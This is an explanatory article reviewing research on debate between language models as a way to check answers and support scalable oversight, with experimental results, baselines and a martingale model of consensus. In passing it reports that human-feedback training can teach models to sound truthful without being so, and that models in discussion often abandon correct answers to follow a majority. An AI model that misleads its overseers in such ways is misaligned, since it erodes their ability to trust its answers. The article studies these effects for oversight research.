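# Debate between language models as a way to check answers, and its limits in science and other technical fields

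## What debate between models is for, and what it must be compared with

Debate between language models is a group of methods for checking their answers. Two or more models answer a question, criticise one another's reasoning and reply to the criticism, and then a vote or a judge decides which answer to accept. Some researchers use debate to improve the models' answers, and others use it to help a person or a weaker model supervise a stronger model.

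The need for debate arises when a model gives an answer that its user cannot check, such as a long mathematical proof. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had mathematicians grade 200 solutions that leading models had written to recent olympiad-level problems. The grading took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution, even though most graders had advanced degrees and all had the official solutions. Other work is hard to check for other reasons. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a human judge who cannot tell from reading computer code whether it will run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal contract of several thousand pages, which would take even expert lawyers a very long time to verify. Open-ended research has no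 answer key to grade against, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, count it among the tasks that most need new methods.

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided. Much of the interest in it comes from training. Developers train their models partly with human ratings, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches models to sound truthful, whether or not they are. A user who has to decide whether to act on a model's research conclusion faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

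The hope behind debate is that pointing out a flaw is easier than finding the right answer, and that judging a flaw is easier still once somebody has pointed it out. In the contract example, a second model would search the thousands of pages and quote a few suspect lines, and the human would read only those. *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives some general support for this. It groups several phenomena under the label "generation-verification gap", meaning that models are better at checking outputs than producing them. One concerns facts, since picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it. Another concerns computation, since for many problems checking a solution takes less work than finding one.

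But a general advantage does not guarantee that a particular critic will find a particular flaw. *QED* (2026), a system that writes mathematical proofs, at first used the same model to write proofs and, in separate calls, to check them. The checker often missed subtle errors. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker checkers among the 29 they tested marked nearly every step as correct.

### The 2018 proposal

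Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, first proposed debate as a way to supervise AI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their game, two models see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. The models take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The method depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they stated explicitly that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

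Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first model objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows only this line of dispute, so the judge never hears about the beaches or Alaska's summer weather. If both sides argue well, that one line is evidence of how the full set of possible arguments would come out. An analogy with complexity theory suggests that debate could in principle settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone. Irving and colleagues compare it to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good but can count the score when the game is over.

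Debate was first proposed mainly as a way to train models. Two copies of a model would debate each other repeatedly, dishonest arguments would lose, and the trained model could then answer questions without a debate. Using debate to check an answer when someone needs it became prominent later, and most experiments so far test that use.

In 2018 language models could not hold such a debate, so the authors tried it on pictures of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The judge was a small image-recognition program that saw only a few pixels of each picture. Given six pixels chosen at random from the digit's strokes, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. The authors then let two players who could see the whole picture choose the pixels. One player had to claim the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. They could choose pixels to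 mislead the judge, but they could not falsify them. The authors played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the picture as a success for the liar if any of the lies worked. The honest player won on 88.9% of pictures. With four pixels instead of six, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% when the pixels were random and 85.2% when the players chose them.

Those figures depend on the liar committing to one false digit at the start. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The debaters also see evidence that is hidden from the judge. Irving and colleagues chose this information gap deliberately, as a stand-in for debaters who think better than the judge, but it is an imperfect one. The result is good evidence that rivals who select true facts can help a judge who lacks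 those facts, but much weaker evidence that they can help a judge who has all the facts and cannot follow the reasoning.

The paper itself raises that worry. It describes a hypothetical dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to one small inference, and the judge must then rule on a statement full of unfamiliar words. The paper also raises the question of whether people would simply side with whatever they already believed.

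### Two procedures with one name

Researchers have since used the word "debate" for different things. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of debate among models and found no widely accepted definition. Some researchers require the models to reach a common answer, some do not, and some put a judge in charge.

Consensus debate has no outside judge; several models answer the question, read one another's answers, revise, and settle the result by a vote. Much of the literature calls this multi-agent debate, or MAD. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents an early and influential version and illustrates it with a school math problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, so the total is 175 + 140 + 280 =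 595 gems. Two copies of one model worked on the problem separately, and one answered 225 and the other 595. Each then read the other's working and tried again. The copy that had answered 225 now had the right number of rubies, but it subtracted 35 from the emeralds as well and got 560. After one more exchange, both copies answered 595.

A vote on the first answers would have been a tie, so the discussion helped here. But in its last message, the copy that had been wrong states that it agrees with the other copy and does not redo the sum, so it is unclear whether it followed the other copy's argument or just adopted its answer.

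Judged debate descends from the 2018 proposal. Models argue about an answer before a separate judge, human or model, who gives the verdict. Suppose a model answers the gem problem with 560, using the faulty working above. A second model replies that the working subtracts 35 from the emeralds, but the question subtracts 35 only from the rubies. The judge can then reject 560 by rereading one sentence of the question, without solving the problem. In this form, the model that answers is the proposer, and the model that assesses the answer is the critic, which is free to agree. In another common form, the experimenter assigns one debater to defend 560 and the other to defend 595, and the judge picks between them.

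In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) rightly insist on separating consensus debate from judged debate. Consensus debate produces an answer. It doesn't require anyone more or less capable than the participants, and if they all share a mistake, the vote will confirm it. In a judged debate, a proposer and a critic argue over an existing answer and a judge rules on it. Rejecting a wrong answer of 560 does not by itself produce the right one, 595, and the ruling is only as good as the judge's ability to use what the debaters say. Because of these differences, good results for one procedure are not evidence that the other works.

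### What debate has to beat

A debate that ends in the right answer is weak evidence that debating helped, because a simpler procedure might have reached the same answer. Researchers therefore compare debate with simpler procedures, called baselines, and use each comparison to answer a different question.

The simplest baseline for consensus debate is one model answering alone. Beating it shows that using several models and several rounds helps, but not whether the gain comes from the discussion or from having several answers. Sample-and-vote separates the two by drawing several independent answers, with no discussion, and taking the most frequent one. The method, also called self-consistency or majority voting, comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) treats it as a debate with zero rounds. In that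 paper's notation, *N* models give first answers *y*₁, …, *y*_N and a voting rule *V* returns the most common. Consensus debate applies the same *V* after the models have revised their answers *T* times, so the difference between the two results is the contribution of the discussion. In Du and colleagues' figures for school mathematics, one model alone scored 77%, a vote 81% and debate 85%, so half of the improvement came from voting alone.

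The comparison is fair only if both methods may use the same amount of computation. Three models that each answer once and then revise twice write nine answers, so a vote among three answers is too weak a baseline. Matching the number of answers may still favor debate, because each revision also requires a model to read what the others wrote. A count of tokens processed (tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write) includes that reading. Sample-and-vote works only when separate answers can match, so it is easy to use with numbers but not with proofs.

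Judged debate needs other baselines, because it tests the judge's performance. The most basic is how well the judge answers alone, since a judge who already knows the answer will score well even if the debate didn't help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore ask their judges for an answer both before and after the debate. One judge, the model Claude Sonnet 4, was right 85% of the time before reading the debates and 79% afterwards, though the drop fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When evidence is hidden from the judge, it also helps to test the judge with that evidence, since this shows how much of the information gap the debate closed.

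The judge assessing alone is a slightly different baseline. The judge sees the question and the proposer's answer, but no arguments for or against it, and says whether the answer is right. Judging a finished answer is a different task from producing one, and this baseline shows whether a critic adds anything to the judge's own reading.

Debate must also be compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer before the judge and nobody opposes it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to find out whether opposition itself matters, or only hearing more argument. They doubled the consultant's word allowance so that the judge would have as much to read per round as in a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person who questions a single model and then decides whether to accept its answer is already in the position of a consultancy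 judge.

Experimenters usually assign the consultant's side at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues did this to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the adviser is often dishonest. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, warn that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline, because a real model would usually argue for the right answer more often. They also ran open consultancy, where the model chooses its own side, and Elasky and colleagues made that version their main baseline. A finding that debate beats consultancy is much stronger evidence for debate if the consultancy was open.

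### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

Most of these comparisons use accuracy, the share of answers or verdicts that are right. For a judge who accepts or rejects proposed answers, accuracy combines false acceptance (approving a wrong answer) with false rejection (turning down a right one). If 90 of 100 proposed answers are right, a judge who approves everything is 90% accurate but catches none of the wrong answers.

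Real checkers come close to approving everything. In Pandit and colleagues' test, 1,080 of the 1,860 graded steps were correct, so answering "correct" every time would score 58%. The scores they report for Llama-3.3-70B imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the faulty ones. Its accuracy works out at about 61%, and a reader who saw only that figure would not know how few faulty steps it caught.

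The two errors also have different consequences. When the judge's verdicts serve as rewards in training, Elasky and colleagues note, a false acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward from a good answer. For someone checking a research conclusion, a false acceptance puts a wrong result into use, and a false rejection wastes sound work or sends it back for review. Which error is worse depends on the use, so a test of a judge should report both rates. Debates over two fixed options, one right and one wrong, are an exception. A judge who picks the wrong option accepts a wrong answer and rejects the right one in the same verdict, so accuracy captures both errors.

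## Running a discussion among several models

A user can run a consensus debate with little more than a short program that passes answers between the models and counts their votes. The program doesn't need access to the models' internals, so it works with any commercial model. The exchange is harder to control, because a model may adopt another model's wrong answer as readily as a right one.

### The original procedure and its results

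Du and colleagues first had each copy of a model answer alone, explaining its reasoning and ending with its answer in a fixed form. In each later round, the program gave each copy the question, its own last response and the full last responses of the others, and asked for an updated answer. After a set number of rounds, the copies nearly always gave the same answer. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, followed the same procedure and then took the majority answer, which settles most remaining disagreements.

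Most of the original tests used three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model from early 2023, and two rounds of debate. On sums with six numbers, one copy was right 67% of the time, while a vote among copies was right 69% of the time and debate 82%. Compared with one copy, debate also raised accuracy from 64% to 71% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, and from 66% to 74% on facts about well-known computer scientists. In a chess test, it raised the share of legal moves from 29% to 45%.

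The arithmetic result is the most convincing because voting barely helped and debate added almost 13 points. Du and colleagues reported no voting results for the other three tasks because they considered the responses hard to compare, although multiple-choice answers are easy to vote on. They also used only 100 questions each for arithmetic, school mathematics and MMLU, so a gap of four or five points could be chance. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, since current models rarely get such arithmetic wrong.

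Du and colleagues also found questions that every copy answered incorrectly at first but the group eventually answered correctly, which a vote on the first answers could not have achieved. In other cases, the copies converged on a wrong answer, and each copy's output confidently affirmed it.

### One sum worked twice

The problem 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, from the same tests, shows how both things can happen. The products are 315 and 81, so the answer is 246. Suppose three models each answer it alone. Model A gets 246. Model B works from left to right instead of multiplying first, and gets 15,228. Model C multiplies first but takes 15 × 21 to be 305, and gets 236.

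In the first round of discussion, B follows A and C in multiplying first, which corrects its method. But it copies the product 305 from C's working, so it now gives the same wrong answer as C, 236. A and C keep their answers, so the wrong answer leads by two to one.

The outcome then depends on what A wrote in that round. If A included a check (15 × 20 is 300, and one more 15 makes 315), B and C can read it in the second round, redo the multiplication and change their answers to 246. If A only repeated its answer, its message gives B and C no grounds for changing theirs. A then reads two answers that disagree with its own, writes that it has reviewed the other solutions and agrees, and changes its answer to 236.

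| | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2, if A showed a check | After round 2, if A only repeated its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 246 | 246 | 246 | 236 |
| Model B | 15,228 | 236 | 246 | 236 |
| Model C | 236 | 236 | 246 | 236 |
| Vote | tie | 236 | 246 | 236 |

Both discussions end unanimously, so a user who sees only the final answers cannot tell them apart.

### Choosing the set-up

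Motger and colleagues counted 151 different set-ups in the studies they reviewed. In most, every model reads everything the others wrote, word for word, and who reads whom never changes. They concluded that researchers had adopted this design by convention and seldom compared it with alternatives.

**How many models and rounds.** In Du and colleagues' arithmetic tests, accuracy rose with each added model, and with each added round up to about four. The main argument against large groups is the amount of text the models must read. If each of *N* models reads *K* others, every round adds *N* × *K* responses to the prompts. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran groups of ten small models in which each read the other nine. A problem took between 17,000 and 29,000 tokens, 2.1 to 3.4 times as many as when the same models revised their answers alone. Three models and two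 rounds is a sensible starting point, and adding more is worthwhile only if a test shows a gain.

**Who reads whom.** In 72% of the set-ups, every model reads every other model's answers. This full connection gives each model the best chance of seeing a correction. If each model reads only a few neighbours, the discussion takes less computation, and Motger and colleagues cite work in which accuracy stayed the same or improved. A chain, where each model builds on the one before, takes little computation but passes errors along. A central model that gathers all the answers makes the result more consistent, but its errors affect the whole discussion.

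Reading fewer peers does little to stop models from following the majority. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how often a model adopted the most common answer of the previous round. For Qwen2.5-7B on hard arithmetic problems, the rate was 73% when it read nine peers and 69% when it read two.

The order in which a model reads the answers can also affect its accuracy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, put the correct answers last and raised the accuracy of a very small model, Qwen2.5-3B, by 22.8% on two reasoning tasks. The stronger GPT-4o-mini gained only 3 to 4%. Since nobody knows the correct answer in real use, they also tried putting the most supported answer last, which gave smaller gains. But this gives extra weight to the majority even when it is wrong. Shuffling the order in each round is safer and requires no extra model calls.

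**Roles.** About half of the set-ups give the models different characters, such as a doctor and a mathematician, or opposing positions to defend. This is meant to bring in different lines of reasoning and ensure that at least one model objects. Du and colleagues raised their MMLU score from 71% to 74% by assigning professions, which amounts to about three more correct answers.

Accuracy also depends on which model plays which role. In *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three models each write a trial response for every role on every question. All three models scored the responses, and the model with the highest score for a role was given that role. They tested this on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in a format where each role stands for a different method of reasoning. Accuracy was 66% with this method, against 59% when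 the best single model filled every role and 54 to 60% when roles were assigned at random. But with three roles, the method requires writing and scoring nine trial responses before the discussion starts. A poor choice of models for the roles can also make debate less accurate than no debate. On a test about everyday photographs, the model Pixtral scored 70% alone and 62% when it argued both sides and judged the result.

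**When to stop.** Many set-ups run a fixed number of rounds for every question, which wastes effort on easy ones. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, found that the procedure of Du and colleagues used about 13 times as many tokens as a single step-by-step answer. In their alternative, two different models first answer separately, and the process stops if their answers match. Otherwise the two models criticise each other's reasoning while the program checks whether they are swapping answers or both repeating their own, which are signs of a useless debate. If either pattern occurs twice in a row, or the rounds run out, the program brings in more models for a weighted vote. Some of these read a summary of the debate, and others solve the problem from scratch.

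This method scored 54% on GPQA, against 51% for the best rival. Liu and colleagues report that when the first two models agreed, their answer was right more than 75% of the time. That may be accurate enough to end a discussion early, but an error rate close to 25% would be far too high to treat agreement as proof.

**How to combine the final answers.** Among the set-ups with a defined rule, 46% take a majority vote and 21% continue until everyone agrees, usually with a cap on the number of rounds. A vote takes little computation and lets a minority keep its answer to the end, while requiring unanimity gives the minority more reason to yield. Some researchers weight each vote by the model's stated confidence. This looks unwise for small models at least, since Bertalanič and Fortuna found extreme overconfidence in all their tests, and debate made stated confidence an even poorer guide to which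 answers were right.

### How right answers get lost

Wynn and colleagues tested groups of three models, drawn from GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion, using 100 questions from each of three test sets. Discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test set, although some of the drops were small. On common-sense questions, it lowered accuracy for every group. The largest loss was on MMLU, where the accuracy of a group with one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40% to 28%. Discussion also raised accuracy in some cases, such as from 88% to 93% on school mathematics for a group with one GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models.

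Wynn and colleagues traced individual answers and found more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model shared it. To discourage agreement for its own sake, Wynn and colleagues then told the models that only correct answers would earn a payoff. The models did not lose significantly fewer right answers, and in many cases they lost more.

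Rates of answer changes are more informative than counts, because a group that starts out mostly right has more right answers to lose. Bertalanič and Fortuna give the share of right answers that models abandoned from one round to the next, and the share of wrong answers that they corrected. They tested the models on GSM-Hard, a set of school problems with unusually large numbers, and on a selection of difficult MMLU subjects. The last column below gives the result when the models revised their answers without seeing any others.

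| Model and test | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Final vote after discussion | Final vote after revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 6.9% | 18.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 70.0% | 10.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 10.9% | 8.0% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard MMLU | 12.9% | 18.9% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, hard MMLU | 14.8% | 17.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
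| Llama-3.1-8B, hard MMLU | 21.4% | 15.8% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Let *p* be the share of answers that are right before a round of discussion, *v* the share of right answers that models abandon during it, and *r* the share of wrong answers that they correct. After the round, the share of right answers is *p*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *p*)*r*, which is higher than before only if *p* is below *r*/(*r* + *v*). For Qwen on hard MMLU questions, that limit is about 59%. If the rates stayed the same, a round of discussion would lower the accuracy of a group that was already 70% right. The more accurate the models are at the start, the larger *r* must be relative to *v* for discussion to help. At 90% accuracy, *r* must be more than nine times *v*.

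A discussion that includes weaker models can also be less accurate than a strong model alone. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models discussed whether a given answer was correct. Qwen3-4B was right 87.8% of the time alone, but a group of Qwen3-4B and two weaker models was right only 84.5% of the time.

These were all small or fairly weak models. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used five copies of the stronger GPT-4o on harder exam questions and added a control. For questions on which the copies disagreed, they asked each copy to reconsider its answer without seeing the others. The copies changed their answers 37% of the time. Attributing every change during a discussion to the other participants therefore overstates their influence, because many of the changes would have happened anyway.

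Of the answers that survived this control, 29% switched to another copy's answer once the copy was shown what the others had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 295 went from right to wrong, 349 from wrong to right, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Another 487 answers switched only when the copy was also shown the others' reasoning, and of those, 166 went from right to wrong and 146 from wrong to right. GPT-4o therefore did not show the pattern that Wynn and colleagues had found in weaker models, which switched from right to wrong clearly more often than from wrong to right. But the exchange did not improve the majority vote either, which was right on 77.35% of all questions whether the copies had been shown one another's reasoning or had only reconsidered alone.

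Hao and colleagues also controlled how many of the four other answers were correct. A copy ended up right 5.6% of the time when none were correct, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. A single correct answer thus had little effect, which is a serious weakness if a discussion is meant to let one good objection prevail.

These rates differ from model to model. When Hao and colleagues asked other models to reconsider their answers alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of them and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. GPT-4o, from 2024, is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so anyone planning to use a newer model would need to measure that model's rates directly.

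### Why agreement is weak evidence

When three people work separately and reach the same answer, their agreement is evidence that the answer is right. Their agreement is weaker evidence once they have read one another's work, because one of them may have persuaded the other two. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured this effect with three copies each of three small models. They estimated *ρ*, the correlation between copies in whether they answered the same question correctly, and used it to calculate the effective number of independent voters, 3/(1 + 2*ρ*). Three copies count as three voters if their errors are unrelated (*ρ* = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (*ρ* = 1).

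On questions where the three copies initially disagreed, they were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with 1.7 to 2.1 after twelve rounds of reconsidering alone. In three-round discussions, all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than when they worked alone. When a discussion began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, the original majority won 73 to 83% of the time.

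The written arguments don't reliably show why a model changed its answer. Batra and colleagues made models answer right after reading the others' messages, before they could write any reasoning. In 49 to 65% of the cases where a model went on to change its answer, it already gave the new one at that point, compared with 13 to 35% when models changed their answers while reconsidering alone. Much of the explanation in a transcript may therefore come after the model has already decided. Still, in Qwen3.5-9B, the reasoning in another copy's message had about twice as much influence as the bare answer, and wrong reasoning can also influence a model.

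### What to record

The most important entry in the log is each model's first answer, given before it has seen any other model's. Without it, nobody can tell whether the discussion corrected an error or replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The log should also hold each model's answer after every round and the messages it had read by then, in order. In the sum example, A's answers would be logged as 246, 246 and 236. The log would also show that two models disagreed with A just before the change and that A's last message contained no new calculation. This pattern suggests that A gave in to the majority.

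On test questions with known answers, these entries show how often models abandon right answers and how often they correct wrong ones. They also show how often the group agreed on a wrong answer and how often a right answer was outvoted. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that at least one Llama model had the right answer on 69% of the hard MMLU questions, but the group's vote was right on only 45%. A second run, in which the models revise their answers without seeing one another's, shows how many of the changes would have happened without the discussion. The log should also mark answers that the program could not read. Batra and colleagues found these mostly among the first answers, so counting them as wrong makes the discussion look more useful than it was.

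In real use there is no answer key, but the user can check the log for reasons to doubt a unanimous result. If the first answers were split and the minority switched to the majority answer without offering a new calculation or fact, the final agreement provides little more evidence than the original vote. The user can then put the question to models that have not read the discussion.

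## Testing whether discussion adds anything to a vote

Once several models have answered a question separately, they can settle on an answer by voting, without discussion. Researchers have tested whether adding a discussion beats that vote, and whether it beats a larger vote that uses the same amount of compute. Most of these tests used small models, and discussion usually did no better than either vote.

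### Five copies, with and without discussion

Choi and colleagues gave seven sets of questions to five copies of one model. Six sets covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic and common sense, and the last asked which of two replies was more helpful and less harmful. The copies read all of one another's answers, read only some of them, or sent their answers to a central copy that combined them. Each arrangement ran for two, three or five rounds, giving nine set-ups. The table gives average accuracy over the seven sets.

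| Model | One copy alone | Best of the nine debate set-ups | Vote on the first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote used five answers per question, while even two rounds of discussion used fifteen. When every Qwen copy read all the others' answers, more discussion lowered the average, from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

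For Qwen, though, voting's entire lead comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate set-up 76%. Over the other six sets, the same set-up averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, voting still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded. So discussion greatly reduced accuracy on arithmetic but made little difference on most other kinds of question.

Choi and colleagues also ran smaller checks on stronger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, voting beat the best debate by 0.3 points on school mathematics and tied with it on a test of common sense. With three copies of GPT-4, voting and debate scored within one point of each other on all four tests.

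Their results also cast doubt on some earlier reports that debate beats voting. The program that counts the votes must find the final answer in each response, and it can misread a correct one. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers to school mathematics problems as Du and colleagues had done, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66% alone, 67% with a vote and 75% with debate. Debate's lead over voting came from misread answers. When they told the model to put its final answer in a fixed format, it scored 87% alone, 94% with a vote and 89% with debate.

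### The martingale theorem

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model of debate, a copy's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. A copy with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. (Strictly, the copy draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those counts and then uses them to draw an answer, but the overall probability is the same.) In each round, the copy reads the latest answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the matching count for each.

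Let *p* be a copy's belief in the right answer, *S* the total of its counts, and *n* the number of answers it reads. If the copies it reads also have an average belief of *p*, it can expect *np* of those answers to be right. Its expected new belief is therefore

(*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

The belief may rise or fall in a particular discussion, but its expected value stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game. The average belief meets this condition when the copies start out identical and all read one another.

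Discussion then removes as many right answers as it adds. In the previous section's notation, *pv* = (1 − *p*)*r*, where *v* is the rate of abandoning right answers and *r* is the rate of correcting wrong ones.

The theorem concerns the average copy, so the effect on the vote has to be worked out separately. Suppose there are two possible answers and five copies, each starting with counts of 3 and 2. Without discussion, the number of right answers, *k*, follows the binomial distribution, and the vote is right when *k* is 3, 4 or 5. Those outcomes have probabilities of 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, so the vote is right 68.3% of the time.

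The copies now read one another's answers once. All five see the same *k* right answers and 5 − *k* wrong ones, so each copy's counts become 3 + *k* and 7 − *k*, and its belief becomes (3 + *k*)/10. The copies then answer again and vote.

| Right answers at first (*k*) | Probability | Each copy's new belief | Chance that the new vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 | 31.7% |
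| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 | 94.2% |

The average of *k* is 3, so the average belief is still 0.6. But multiplying each chance in the last column by its probability and adding the results gives 66.7%. The vote is now slightly less accurate because an unlucky first round lowers all five beliefs together. The correlation between any two copies being right rises from 0 to 0.05, which makes the five copies equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.05), or about 4.2, independent voters.

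The loss of 1.6 points is small, but the exchange also raised the number of answers from five to ten. A vote among just nine independent answers would have been right 73.3% of the time.

If the starting counts were 2 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, discussion would raise the vote's accuracy from 31.7% to 33.3%. So with two possible answers, discussion in this model makes the vote more accurate only on questions where the vote is more likely to be wrong than right.

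### What the theorem assumes

The theorem's most important assumption is that a copy adds one count for each answer it reads, whatever reasoning comes with it. A message that exposes a multiplication error therefore has the same effect as a bare wrong answer. The case for debate rests on good arguments being more persuasive than bad ones, and because the theorem assumes they aren't, it cannot show that debate is useless. It implies that debate works only if copies switch to right answers more often than the number of those answers alone would explain.

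Using different models does not by itself meet that need. Choi and colleagues show that if all the models read one another and have the same total count, their pooled belief is still a martingale, even if some start out more accurate than others. Mixing models would help if those with right answers were harder to sway than those with wrong answers.

As evidence for the theorem, Choi and colleagues describe the average accuracy of the five copies as essentially flat from round to round. Qwen's average on medical questions did stay at 80% in all five rounds. But its average on formal logic fell from 49% to 40%, and Llama's on arithmetic rose from 63% to 70% between the first round and the second.

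The published averages may also start too late, because they begin at round 1, while the paper's notation assigns the copies' first answers to round 0. Qwen averaged 54% on arithmetic in round 1, compared with 81% for one copy alone, so most of the harm may have happened before the averages levelled off. The theorem is best treated as a simple reference case. The stronger evidence against discussion comes from comparing it with larger votes.

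### Nine answers for each method

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, made that comparison with 23 open-weight models, most with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Each debate had three copies of one model and two rounds of revision, and the vote was among nine independent answers from the same model. Each test had 100 questions, and the table shows the average over all 23 models.

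| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Mean | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate and voting both beat a single answer by about the same amount. Only their difference on common-sense questions is too large to attribute to chance.

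Debate and voting generated nearly the same amount of text, but each debating copy also had to read the others' messages. As a result, debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long to run. A vote that processed as many tokens as the debate could have used about 30 answers, although each additional answer brings a smaller gain.

The discussions corrected more errors than they introduced. Ferreira and colleagues found that answers changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%, where each case is one copy answering one question. The martingale theorem rules out such a net improvement, so it does not describe these models well. However, a larger vote using the same number of answers raised accuracy just as much as discussion did, and that result does not depend on the theorem.

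Nearly all the improvement came from the first exchange. In ten teams of mixed models, the vote was right 84.6% of the time on the first answers and 87.2% after one round of discussion. Accuracy then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% through three more rounds. On common-sense questions, it peaked at 81.0% after the first round and had fallen to 78.6% by the fourth. One round of discussion is therefore usually enough.

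Ferreira and colleagues also found two technical faults that could have reversed their conclusions. In one, long discussions overflowed the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The affected models returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. This made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting in one set of comparisons. After a rerun with larger windows, the gap was 0.1 points.

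The other fault favoured debate. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, debate led voting by 3.2 points because a setting cut off some models' reasoning after 4,096 tokens. The cutoff hurt the independent answers most, since a debating model could still adopt another copy's conclusion. With the proper limit, debate scored 54.3% and voting 54.9%.

The same fault may remain elsewhere in the results. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B scored 72% with one answer, 76% with debate and 61% with a vote among nine answers. A vote should not normally score 11 points below a single answer, so debate's apparent lead there deserves little trust.

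Discussion could still help on some questions even when the average difference is near zero. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tested open-weight models under a shared budget limit and found that debate did very slightly better than voting, with many gains and losses cancelling out. It also tested whether three initial answers could be used to choose which questions to debate. This method could identify questions where debate would do no harm, but not questions where it would help.

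### Personas and mixed teams

If five copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, making them differ might help, and one simple way is to give each copy a character. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 eccentric characters, including a theorist of Baroque music and a Zen master who speaks in riddles. For each model, they picked the three whose descriptions were furthest apart in the model's internal representation. These teams scored 2.7 points lower than ordinary debate on school mathematics and 4.4 points lower on common-sense questions.

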